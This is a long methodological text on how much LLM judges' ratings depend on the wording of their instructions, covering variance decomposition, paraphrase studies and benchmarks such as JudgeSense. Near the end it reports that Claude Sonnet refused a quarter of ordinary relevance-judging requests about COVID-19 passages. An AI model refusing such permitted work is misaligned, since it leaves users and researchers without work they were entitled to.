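At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, which removes most of the visible noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), an LLM judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's omega rose to exactly 1. But some noise can remain. In Yagubyan's experiment, 2.8% of one model's verdicts and 7.9% of the other's went against the majority at temperature zero.

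But the most probable rating can still depend on the wording. Suppose that for one reply, the judge has a 55% probability of giving a 4 and a 45% probability of giving a 3 when asked the original question. With a paraphrase, these change to 48% and 52%. Over many samples, the average ratings would be 3.55 and 3.48, a difference of only 0.07. At temperature zero, the judge returns a 4 every time for the original and a 3 every time for the paraphrase, so each prompt looks consistent, but the difference between them is now a full point.

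Temperature zero can also conceal an effect of wording. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of a score of 4 from 95% to 55%, the judge still outputs 4. Messing (2026) therefore warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a single stable output does not mean the model was certain. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its early word choices can commit it to an answer it would not usually have reached.

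*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses both settings to study models' answers to survey questions. It measures repeat noise as the standard deviation over ten random seeds with one wording, and sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature zero. Using temperature zero keeps sampling noise out of the second measure, but that measure then reflects changes in the most probable answer, which can be larger or smaller than changes in the average answer.

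Using temperature zero also loses the benefit of averaging. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Accuracy at temperature zero was only 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in a single run with sampling, about as much as accuracy varied between runs, though they conclude that turning off sampling harms accuracy. A researcher who will use the judge at temperature zero should test paraphrases at that setting, but measuring how wording affects the judge's average rating requires repeated samples.

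### Correcting the difference between two wordings

With repeated samples, the researcher can compare the average ratings under two wordings and subtract the part of the difference that noise would produce. Oesterheld gives a formula for this. He applied it to reworded versions of the rated text, but it works the same way for reworded questions.

Let X be the judge's rating of a text under one question and Y its rating under the other. The quantity of interest is (E[X] − E[Y])², the squared difference between the two long-run averages. The obvious estimate is the squared difference between the averages of the samples, but this is too large on average. With n samples for each question, its expected value is

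(E[X] − E[Y])² + (Var X + Var Y) / n

The second term appears because each sample average misses the long-run average by a random amount. Squaring turns a miss in either direction into a positive number, so the misses do not cancel out. Oesterheld's estimator subtracts this term:

squared difference of sample means − (Var X + Var Y) / n

Suppose ten ratings under each question have means of 3.4 and 3.0 and variances of 0.5 and 0.7. The squared difference between the means is 0.16, and subtracting the correction of 1.2/10 = 0.12 leaves an estimate of 0.04. Repeat noise alone would produce, on average, three quarters of the squared difference.

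The correction matters even more with fewer samples. If the true squared difference is 0.04 and the researcher asks each question only once, the expected squared difference is 0.04 + 1.2 = 1.24, of which 97% is noise. The researcher also can't correct for that noise, because estimating a variance takes at least two samples. Oesterheld drew 20 to 40 samples for each version, with more for the noisier judges.

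The estimate can be negative. If the means in the example had been 3.2 and 3.0, it would have been 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. Although a squared difference cannot be negative, the researcher should keep these values when averaging over many texts, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high again. The estimate for any one text is also very uncertain. In the original example, noise alone gives the difference between the two means a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the observed difference of 0.4 is weak evidence that the wording affected that text's score.

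Oesterheld squares the difference because he is fairly sure that no unbiased estimator exists for the absolute difference. But squaring discards the direction, so a question that raises every rating by 0.4 gets the same result as one that raises half of them by 0.4 and lowers the rest by the same amount.

A judge that gives every text nearly the same rating would do very well on this measure. To prevent this, Oesterheld divides the result by the variance of the judge's ratings over the whole data set. An average squared difference of 0.04 becomes 0.02 if that variance is 2.0, but 0.40 if the judge barely distinguishes between texts and the variance is only 0.1.

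He points out that a judge can also improve its result by giving more extreme ratings. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2, while ratings split evenly between 1 and 5 have a variance of 4. A judge that switched from the first pattern to the second would halve its measured inconsistency even if its ratings under the two wordings were no closer together. This matters most when researchers use consistency to choose between judges or to train them.

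The same kind of control is useful when the judge gives verdicts instead of ratings. For each of 20 cases, Yagubyan collected 20 verdicts under each of two prompts, and the majority verdict changed in five cases. A majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, which suggests that noise alone would change roughly one case in 20. Most of the five changes therefore probably came from the change of prompt. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase. The JudgeSense benchmark also includes a repeat baseline.

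### Dividing the variance between texts and questions

Comparing questions two at a time becomes awkward when there are many of them, and a squared difference does not show whether a question shifts all ratings or changes their order. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a book in 1972, handles all the questions together. In its simplest form, it describes each rating as a sum:

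rating = overall average + effect of the text + effect of the question + remainder

The effect of the text is how far its rating, averaged over all suitable questions, lies above or below the overall average. The effect of the question is how much higher or lower than the overall average the judge rates texts in general when asked that question. The remainder is what is left of a rating after subtracting the overall average and both effects. The variance of each of these three quantities is called a variance component.

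The components for the invented sycophancy table take only a few steps to calculate:

1. For the remainder, subtract the reply's average and the question's average from each rating and add the overall average. The squares of the results add up to 4.27. Dividing by 8, which is (5 − 1) × (3 − 1), gives 0.53.
2. For the replies, take the variance of the five reply averages and multiply it by 3, the number of questions. The result, 6.43, still contains some of the remainder, so the component is (6.43 − 0.53)/3, or 1.97.
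3. For the questions, take the variance of the three question averages and multiply it by 5, the number of replies. This gives 1.87, and the component is (1.87 − 0.53)/5, or 0.27.

About 71% of the variance therefore comes from differences between replies, 10% from differences in level between questions, and 19% from the remainder.

Dependability is the share of variance due to the texts when the level of the ratings matters as well as their order. For an average over k questions, it is

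text component / (text component + (question component + remainder) / k)

This gives 1.97/2.77, or 0.71, for one question and 0.88 for the average of three. If the researcher only wants to rank the replies, differences in level between the questions don't matter, so the question component drops out of the formula. The results are then 0.79 and 0.92, which equal the level-adjusted intraclass correlation and Cronbach's alpha, respectively.

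The components also show what more data can and cannot fix. If the researcher rates N replies once under each of k questions and reports the average rating, the variance of that average is

text component / N + question component / k + remainder / (N × k)

Adding replies reduces the first and last terms but not the middle one. With 1,000 replies and question A alone, the usual standard error, which accounts only for the choice of replies, would be about 0.05. Including the choice of question raises it to about 0.52. Messing shows the effect in real comparisons of chatbots. When each estimate used a single judge and a single prompt, the 95% confidence intervals became narrower but not more accurate as the number of comparisons grew. At 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over all three judges and five prompts only 78% of the time.

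All of this assumes that the questions are a sample from a larger pool of equally suitable ones. That assumption is natural for paraphrases, but less so for questions A, B and C, which were chosen because each covers a different aspect of sycophancy.

Dependability also varies with the texts. If the five replies had been more alike, with a component of 0.5 instead of 1.97, the dependability of one question would have been 0.38, even with the same differences between questions. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, criticises Choi and colleagues on these grounds for treating a model as unfit to judge if its reliability is below 0.7. He advises reporting the wording component next to any ratio.

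### What repeated runs add

When the judge answers each question about each text only once, the remainder combines repeat noise with the interaction between text and question, which is the tendency of a question to raise or lower the ratings of some texts more than others. Reply 4's low rating under question C could come from either, and one rating for each combination is not enough to tell which.

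Repeating every prompt separates the interaction between text and question from repeat noise. The variance of the repeated ratings within each combination of text and question measures the noise. To estimate the interaction variance, the researcher averages the repeats, calculates the variance left in these averages after removing the overall effects of text and question, and subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of repeats.

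The split determines how the researcher should use further calls to the judge. Suppose repeats showed that 0.40 of the 0.53 was noise. Asking question A five times and averaging the answers would then raise dependability from 0.71 to 0.80. If only 0.05 was noise, the same five calls would raise it only to 0.72. Asking three different questions once each takes fewer calls and gives 0.88 in both cases.

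Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a larger example with simulated ratings of 120 short texts by language learners. Three models rated each text under four wordings, with five runs for each combination. Within a single combination of model and wording, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.91 to 0.94. But once other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating for ranking the texts was only 0.74. The main options for improving it were:

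| Calls per text | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|
| One call | 0.74 |
| One wording, one model, five runs | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one model, one run each | 0.84 |
| Two wordings on each of two models, one run each | 0.88 |

Kishore chose the variances in advance, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but does not show how large each effect is in practice. In a real example from Messing, three judges assessed the safety of 141 chatbot replies under several wordings. The effect of wording that all the judges shared accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, because the same change in wording affected different judges differently. A researcher with only one judge could not separate these two effects and would see both as the effect of wording.

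Repeat noise also accounted for less than 0.5% in Messing's study, mainly because it averages out over many replies. Messing estimates that using three wordings and three judges, with no repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single wording and judge. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

These proportions may not carry over to other tasks, or even to another measure of the same texts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) studied creative writing by models rather than judging. It found that variation between runs accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in fluency.

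### How many paraphrases to use

Zhu proposes measuring the effect of wording directly by having a judge score 210 responses under three paraphrases of the scoring instruction, with the responses and the scoring checklist unchanged. He rejects repeated runs of one prompt as a substitute. In a small pilot, his judge gave each of 20 responses the same score on both runs, which produces a reliability of 1.000 whether the judge is good or bad.

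The researcher has not yet run the study with a real judge, but he simulated it 200 times under each of several conditions. In one, the judge always gave the same prompt the same score, but its scores varied between paraphrases. The true variance due to wording was 0.175, and the mean estimate was 0.177. Mean dependability was 0.865. This shows that the researcher can detect the effect of wording even when repeating a prompt doesn't change its score.

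Any single study, however, could be far off. The standard deviation of the estimates was 0.183, larger than the variance itself. The 5th and 95th percentiles of dependability were 0.667 and 0.988. Two researchers using the same judge and the same design could therefore disagree, with one concluding that the wording hardly mattered and the other that the judge was unreliable.

The study contains 210 responses but only three paraphrases, so any estimate of the variance between paraphrases has to come from three average scores. More responses to each paraphrase would make these averages more precise, but there would still be only three. If the effects of the paraphrases follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from k paraphrases has a typical error of about √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance, which is 100% of the true variance when k = 3.

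The same assumption gives approximate results for other numbers of paraphrases, using Zhu's deterministic judge, whose true dependability is about 0.85:

| Paraphrases | Typical error of the wording variance | Middle 90% of dependability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.66 to 0.99 |
| 6 | 63% | 0.72 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.78 to 0.91 |

Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases. Ten are clearly better than three but still leave considerable uncertainty, so a study should report an interval along with its estimate.

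Fewer paraphrases may be enough if the researcher only cares about the order of the texts. The estimate of how much the wording changes their order uses data from every text, but the estimate of how much it shifts the average has only one data point per paraphrase. In Kishore's example with four wordings, both variances were estimated at about 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.041 to 0.068 for changes in order and 0.016 to 0.996 for shifts in the average.

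Once the researcher knows how much the wording matters, fewer paraphrases are enough to steady the ratings. With the components from the sycophancy table, averaging over three paraphrases raises dependability from 0.71 to 0.88, five raise it to 0.92 and ten to 0.96. A sensible plan is therefore to use ten or more paraphrases in a pilot and three to five in the main study. Two runs of each prompt are enough for the pilot, because the estimate of repeat noise combines all the texts and paraphrases. With 200 texts and ten paraphrases, the pilot takes 4,000 calls, which would cost less than a dollar at the price Simons and colleagues paid for their 77,197 prompts.

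More paraphrases do not help if they are poorly chosen. Kishore warns that near-identical wordings hide the judge's sensitivity to wording, while wordings that change the scoring criteria exaggerate it. He advises having two experts confirm that the paraphrases are equivalent before collecting ratings. A single faulty prompt can account for most of the measured effect of wording. When Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Without that prompt, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including it and marking the incomplete answers wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

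## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

To measure how much an instruction's wording matters, researchers have the judge rate the same texts under several differently worded instructions. The changes range from a few typing errors to whole prompts by different writers. Some experiments also separate the effect of wording from the variation in ratings that occurs when the same prompt is repeated.

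### Paraphrases in place of raters

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026, first posted in 2024) automate Törnberg's advice to treat each paraphrase as a rater in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. The researcher supplies one prompt, and a separate language model called PEGASUS writes ten paraphrases of it. The judge then labels the same texts, up to 500 of them, under every paraphrase. The prompt stability score is Krippendorff's alpha across the ten sets of labels. The sentence that sets the answer format stays the same, so the score should reflect changes to the rest of the wording.

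The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap. The program draws texts from the set at random, allowing repeats, recalculates alpha, and does this many times to see how much alpha varies. The interval therefore reflects variation due to the choice of texts but not the choice of paraphrases, and ten other paraphrases could give an alpha outside it.

The researchers also vary how freely PEGASUS rewords the instructions, using 25 temperature settings from 0.1 to 5.0. At low settings it produces close rewordings that a researcher might plausibly have written. At high settings the paraphrases drift in meaning and eventually become garbled, so a drop in agreement is informative about the judge mainly at low settings. As a rough guide, they look for an alpha of at least 0.8 up to a temperature of about 2.

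They tested GPT-3.5 on six collections of political texts, with two labelling tasks for each. When they repeated the original prompt 30 times, agreement was high on most tasks. Under paraphrase, seven of the twelve tasks fell quickly below 0.8 or swung widely at fairly low temperatures:

- whether a tweet is for or against Donald Trump, both with and without a third option for neither
- which issue a British survey respondent considers most important, with 6 categories and with 12
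- whether a *New York Times* article is positive, negative or neutral, both for all articles and for short ones only
- whether an American voter chose Biden or Trump, given a profile that leaves out the voter's party and ideology

These tasks failed for different reasons. The voter profiles without political information gave the judge little evidence to use, and this task was also the least stable when the prompt stayed the same. It was not among the unstable tasks when the profiles included party and ideology. On the survey answers, the judge often ignored the requested format. Agreement rose sharply for both sets of categories once Barrie and colleagues removed the malformed answers, so most of the apparent instability came from formatting rather than from how the judge understood the issues. Removing malformed answers improved agreement only slightly on the voter profiles.

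A task's score also depends on which version of alpha is used. The researchers expected placing British party manifestos on a ten-point ideology scale to be harder than choosing between left and right, but the ten-point results were highly stable under repetition. The two results are not directly comparable, because the researchers calculated alpha for the ten-point scale with partial credit for near misses, whereas left-right labels can only match or differ.

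The GPT-3.5 analyses cost about $158 in total, and as little as 2% of the texts was enough to recover the main pattern for most tasks. The results are less useful today because GPT-3.5 is an old model. In a small comparison on the manifestos, GPT-4o was more stable than an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both when the prompt stayed the same and when it changed. With any model, the judge labels each text only once per paraphrase, so the score also drops if the judge gives different answers to the same prompt. Barrie and colleagues report a separate score for repetition but don't compare the two.

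### Agreement beyond repeat noise

JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, builds this comparison into the result. It contains 880 texts or pairs of texts from existing collections with human labels, and covers four tasks:

- factuality: is a statement correct? (250 statements)
- coherence: how well does a summary hold together, from 1 to 5? (250 summaries)
- relevance: which of two passages better answers a query? (250 pairs)
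- preference: which of two chatbot responses is better? (130 pairs)

Each task has five instructions, and each text or pair of texts comes with two of them. For example, two of the coherence instructions are "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)" and "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)." Both also tell the judge to return only a number. The judge is given the text twice under each of the two instructions. In the two tasks that compare texts, it is given every pair in both orders.

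The researchers use these answers to calculate repeat agreement, the share of texts on which the judge gives the same answer when the instruction stays the same. They also calculate paraphrase agreement, the share on which it gives the same answer when the instruction is reworded. The loss due to wording is repeat agreement minus paraphrase agreement. If repeat agreement is 98% and paraphrase agreement is 90%, the loss is 8 percentage points.

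The 25 judges tested came from eight vendors, not including OpenAI. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero. The averages below leave out any judge whose repeat agreement on the task was under 0.90.

| Task | Judges in the average | Average loss | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
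| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

The last column uses a threshold of two percentage points, the smallest loss that the researchers consider important in practice. They acknowledge that they chose it after seeing the first judge's results. A test against zero would be less informative, because two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same answer probabilities, and with enough data any difference becomes statistically significant.

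The standard errors are grouped by vendor because models from one vendor share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and if one of them is sensitive to wording, the others may well be too. Treating all 25 as independent would make the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller, and all four tasks would then pass the threshold. With grouping, preference just misses the threshold after a correction for testing four tasks, and relevance misses it by more. The losses on these two tasks may still be important, but the evidence is too weak to say so.

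The large loss for coherence comes mostly from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer than a yes-or-no question does. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, which is about 1.3 times the loss for factuality instead of three times. Most changes on the five-point scale were by a single point, but the larger figure still applies to anyone who uses those ratings. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in the judge's confidence that a five-point scale would reveal, so the small losses on the other tasks do not prove that the judges were more consistent there.

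The loss on coherence varied widely between judges, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Model size predicted the loss poorly. On relevance, three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had losses of 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036. The benchmark is too small to rank judges with similar losses. In 36 of the 87 combinations of judge and task that the researchers consider readable, the measured loss was smaller than the smallest effect the data could reliably detect.

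### Why a noisy judge can look robust

The averages leave out judges with low repeat agreement because subtraction makes them look better than they should. Two judges show this problem on coherence. The third row is Claude Haiku again, but run inside an agent harness, a program that sent it the texts in batches of fifty and didn't let the researchers control temperature.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Paraphrase agreement | Loss |
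|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | 0.054 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in the harness | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.124 |

DeepSeek changed its rating on 38% of the summaries when the instruction changed, compared with only 21% for Claude Haiku. DeepSeek still looks almost four times as robust in the last column, where its confidence interval includes zero. Its loss is small because it also changed its rating on 33% of the summaries when the instruction stayed the same.

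The same effect appears within one model. In the harness, Claude Haiku agreed with itself less often under both conditions, but its agreement across repeats fell more than its agreement across rewordings, so the measured loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. Someone who compared only the losses would wrongly conclude that the harness had made the judge more robust.

The mathematics explains why. Suppose the judge gives a text rating k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. The expected loss for that text is

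½ × the sum over all ratings of (p_k − q_k)²

For a yes-or-no question this is (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of a yes under the two wordings, which is the same squared difference that Oesterheld's formula estimates. Suppose a rewording moves one judge's probability of a yes from 95% to 5%, and another judge's from 60% to 40%. The more likely answer changes from yes to no in both cases, but the first judge loses 0.81 and the second only 0.04. The second judge's behaviour did change less, but that doesn't show that its answers are more dependable, since it gives the same answer to both wordings only 48% of the time.

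A reader therefore needs to see repeat agreement alongside the loss. The cut-off of 0.90 removes the worst cases but also changes the averages. With every judge included, the loss for coherence falls from 0.181 to 0.158, while the other three losses change by at most 0.005.

### The withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review and describe its flaws in detail. Its 75 texts were hardcoded in the program, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always chose A looked perfect. Most judges earned a perfect consistency score that reflected only this layout.

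The worst flaw for a study of wording was an instruction that reversed the meaning of yes and no by asking whether a response contained factual errors. The mistake was noticeable because every judge showed nearly the same apparent rate of disagreement. Real sensitivity to wording varies between models, so a constant rate suggests a fault in the test.

The first version also used only three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The three models had similar results because they came from the same vendor. With 25 judges, the gap between the most and least sensitive judges on coherence is 0.270, larger than the median judge's gap of 0.146 between its best and worst tasks. The researchers have retracted their original conclusion.

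Their first attempts at a replacement also had faults. In one, the program assigned instructions to statements in a fixed rotation that accidentally matched the alternation of true and false statements, so the correct answer could be predicted from the instructions alone. The researchers found this fault by checking how well a rule that ignores the meaning of the text could score. In the released version, always choosing A scores 50% on both comparison tasks, and choosing the longer answer scores 48% on relevance and 51% on preference.

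### Small edits and the graded response model

Choi and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, make much smaller changes. They create three variants of each prompt: one with typos in up to five words ("tsak" for "task"), one with three extra line breaks, and one with five words replaced by synonyms ("assess" for "evaluate").

They do not compare the ratings directly. Instead they fit a graded response model, which the psychologist Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for tests whose answers earn graded marks. In an examination, the model separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each text takes the place of a student, and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model works as follows:

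1. Every text has a hidden quality, a number on a scale where the average text is at 0 and most texts lie between −2 and 2.
2. When the judge reads the text under one version of the prompt, it forms an impression equal to that quality plus a random error.
3. The version of the prompt has a series of thresholds. If the impression lies above the threshold for a 4 but below the threshold for a 5, the judge gives a 4.
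4. The version also has a discrimination, which is high if the random errors are small.

The probability that the text gets a rating of at least k is then

1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

Suppose the original prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a 4. A text with a quality of 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text with a quality of 0 has a 27% chance. If the threshold for a 5 is 1.5, the better text has a 27% chance of a 5 and a 46% chance of a 4. With a discrimination of 4, the chances of at least a 4 would be 88% and 12%, so the prompt would separate the two texts more sharply. If the typing errors leave the discrimination at 2 but raise the threshold for a 4 from 0.5 to 0.8, the better text's chance of at least a 4 drops from 73% to 60%.

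In the model, each text has the same quality under all four versions of the prompt, but each version has its own thresholds and discrimination. A low rating can therefore result from either a poor text or a strict prompt. Fitting the model produces an estimate of each text's quality and a measure of its uncertainty. Choi and colleagues then calculate two figures.

The first, prompt consistency, measures whether a rating means the same thing under each of the four versions. For each version, they take all the texts with a given rating, calculate how much their estimated qualities vary, and average this over the ratings. Prompt consistency is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean, and it should be at most 0.10. If the averages are 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30, prompt consistency is about 0.05 and the judge passes. If they are 0.30, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.33, it is about 0.2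 and the judge fails.

The second, marginal reliability, is

variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average squared uncertainty)

Marginal reliability should be at least 0.70. A low value means the ratings carry too little information to tell the texts apart. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 0.80 and the average squared uncertainty is 0.20, marginal reliability is 0.80.

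Choi and colleagues tested seven judges at temperature zero on 20 criteria: four for summaries, five for replies in a conversation, five for chatbot responses and six for generated images. They found none reliable across all settings. GPT-4o met both cut-offs on six of the 20 criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash on three, and the smaller of two Qwen3 models on none. No judge met the first cut-off on any image criterion, where the figures ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

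Marginal reliability on the images was nevertheless high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but it was between 0.34 and 0.53 on one conversation criterion, whether a reply is understandable. The scales probably explain much of this difference. The images were rated on an 11-point scale, but understandability was rated 0 or 1, so each rating gave much less information about the text. When the researchers lengthened the scale for naturalness from three points to five, GPT-4o's marginal reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95. Lengthening it again to seven points brought no consistent gain.

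They also conclude that larger models rate text more consistently, but their own figures are mixed. On their measure of prompt consistency, where lower is better, GPT-4o scores 0.06 for the fluency of summaries and GPT-4o-mini scores 0.60. For coherence, GPT-4o scores 0.29 and GPT-4o-mini scores 0.06. The larger Qwen3 model does better than the smaller one on all four summary criteria but worse on the coherence of chatbot responses, with 0.78 against 0.21. These figures fit the irregular Qwen3 results in JudgeSense better than the conclusion about larger models does.

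Both studies had Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models rate the coherence of summaries from SummEval. Of the three, only Gemini passes both of Choi and colleagues' tests, with scores of 0.09 and 0.89. But in JudgeSense, it repeated its rating on 98.6% of the summaries when the wording stayed the same and on only 68.8% when the wording changed. This loss of 0.298 is well above the average.

Part of the difference must come from the edits, since replacing a few words changes a prompt less than writing a new sentence. Choi and colleagues' prompt is also longer and defines coherence, which the JudgeSense instructions do not, and more detailed criteria tended to improve prompt consistency in their tests. But the measures also differ. If a variant raised every rating by one point, texts that shared a rating would still share one, and prompt consistency would be perfect. The model would just record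 lower thresholds for that variant. JudgeSense would count each of those ratings as a disagreement. A judge can therefore pass on prompt consistency even if a text's rating changes when someone edits the prompt.

As printed in the paper, the original prompt for summaries first gives a rating scale of 1 to 3 and then one of 1 to 5. The prompt for conversations contains a similar contradiction. If the judges received the prompts in this form, some of the measured instability may come from the conflicting scales.

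### Larger changes to the prompt

Yagubyan's two prompts for comparing answers have different openings and different step-by-step instructions. One opening refers to an "impartial judge" and the other to a "fair and unbiased evaluator." The majority verdict differed between the prompts in two of ten comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and three of ten for GPT-4.1-mini.

The change of prompt also affected the noise. The share of verdicts that went against the majority changed by 13.4 percentage points on average, and was usually higher with the second prompt. Repeating a prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 trials matched the majority over 50 trials with a probability of 95% on average, but the majority under another prompt may still favor the other answer.

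In ordinary use, a researcher would probably see fewer than one verdict in four change. When the judges rated the paired answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When answers are this close, even a small effect from the wording can change the winner. Replacing one judge with the other changed the majority verdict about as often as rewording did, on seven of 29 pairs.

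Another design has several people write a prompt for the same task. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, gave the same guidelines to 15 researchers and 15 language models. Each wrote three prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query: one for a yes-or-no answer, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the better of two passages. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. Three judges applied the usable prompts to two collections with official human labels.

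Here the outcome is agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa for the first two formats and by the share of correct choices for pairs. This is a less direct test of consistency. Two prompts can match the human labels equally often and still disagree with each other, if their errors fall on different passages. But a large variance between prompts does show that the choice of prompt matters. For the prompts by human writers, the variances were:

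| Judge | Yes or no | Grade from 0 to 3 | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.073 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.051 | 0.005 | 0.073 |

Arabzadeh and Clarke write that grades are the most sensitive to the prompt and the other two formats the least, but these variances suggest the opposite. The low variances for grades don't necessarily show that the judges are reliable. Mistral's average kappa for grades was only 0.004, which is no better than chance, and a judge that fails under every prompt has little room to vary.

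GPT-4o's variance of 0.139 on pairs corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences that large suggest that some prompts failed almost completely, rather than that wording had many small effects. When language models wrote the prompts instead of people, GPT-4o's variance on pairs rounded to zero and its average share of correct choices rose from 58% to 85%. The language models' prompts were a milder test because their wording was more uniform. No single prompt worked best for all three judges.

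The most extreme results come from *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models give stable answers to questions of legal interpretation. A US federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has consulted models on such a question, the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. The study used 138 invented insurance claims, 15 models and nine forms of the question. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of claim and model produced the same conclusion under all nine forms.

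Most of these forms, however, are not paraphrases. One reverses the order of "yes or no". Others ask whether the person is *not* covered, whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, or which of two options is correct. For three of the forms, a "yes" means the claim is not covered, so they test whether the model can handle negation as well as whether it has a stable view of the claim.

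The counts suggest that some models' answers did not depend on the claim at all. A model that always answers "yes", and always picks the same letter when given two options, would judge a claim covered under five forms and not covered under four, or the reverse. One of the smallest models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, produced this five-to-four split on 129 of the 138 claims. GPT-4 did much better, with at least seven matching answers on 125 claims. The True Response Inconsistency scale of the MMPI detects the same habit of indiscriminate answering in people.

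Four of the nine forms accounted for about two thirds of the minority answers. Without them, the models were unanimous in about a third of cases instead of fewer than 1%. That is still poor, and even simply reversing "yes or no" affected some models. But the figure of nine in 2,070 comes from mostly small models answering difficult questions, so it should not be used to estimate how often an ordinary paraphrase changes a judge's verdict. Purushothama and colleagues also warn that a lawyer who wants a particular conclusion could keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

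An earlier study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi is closer to a pure paraphrase test. He generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five contract disputes and found the models unreliable, though how unreliable depended partly on how he processed their output.

### Whether the scoring creates the sensitivity

As Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise it, Andong Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the prompt sensitivity in published studies comes from how researchers score the answers. Some scoring programs compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option rather than checking a written answer. Others accept an answer only if it matches an expected string exactly, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. When Hua and colleagues used an LLM judge to score the answers instead, the results varied less between prompts.

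Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this finding makes their own question more pressing. Hua and colleagues studied models that answer test questions, and their remedy is to have an LLM judge score the answers. If the judge removes the variation between prompts, researchers still have to find out how much its verdicts depend on its own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that their judges choose from a few fixed answers, which a strict program reads, so lenient scoring cannot have inflated their figures.

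The first part of the reply is convincing. The second does not fully answer Hua and colleagues' objection, which is about overly rigid scoring. JudgeSense counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, so an instruction that leads to more unreadable answers will appear to change the judge's verdicts. This clearly happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on relevance. The program could not read 33% of its answers under one instruction and 12% under the other, and the researchers say that its measured loss of 0.158 is not evidence about wording.

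Refusals made the same result even harder to interpret. The passages were about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet refused a quarter of the requests, while Claude Haiku refused none. Claude Sonnet's paraphrase agreement could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75, depending on what one assumes about the missing answers.

The objection fails for coherence, however, because none of the 25 judges gave unreadable answers more than 0.8% of the time, far too rarely to explain an average loss of 0.181. On relevance, the judges included in the average gave unreadable answers up to 9% of the time, and the average loss was only 0.034. Answers that are unreadable under one wording will often be unreadable under the other too, and these cases mostly cancel out, but unreadable answers could still account for part of so small a loss.

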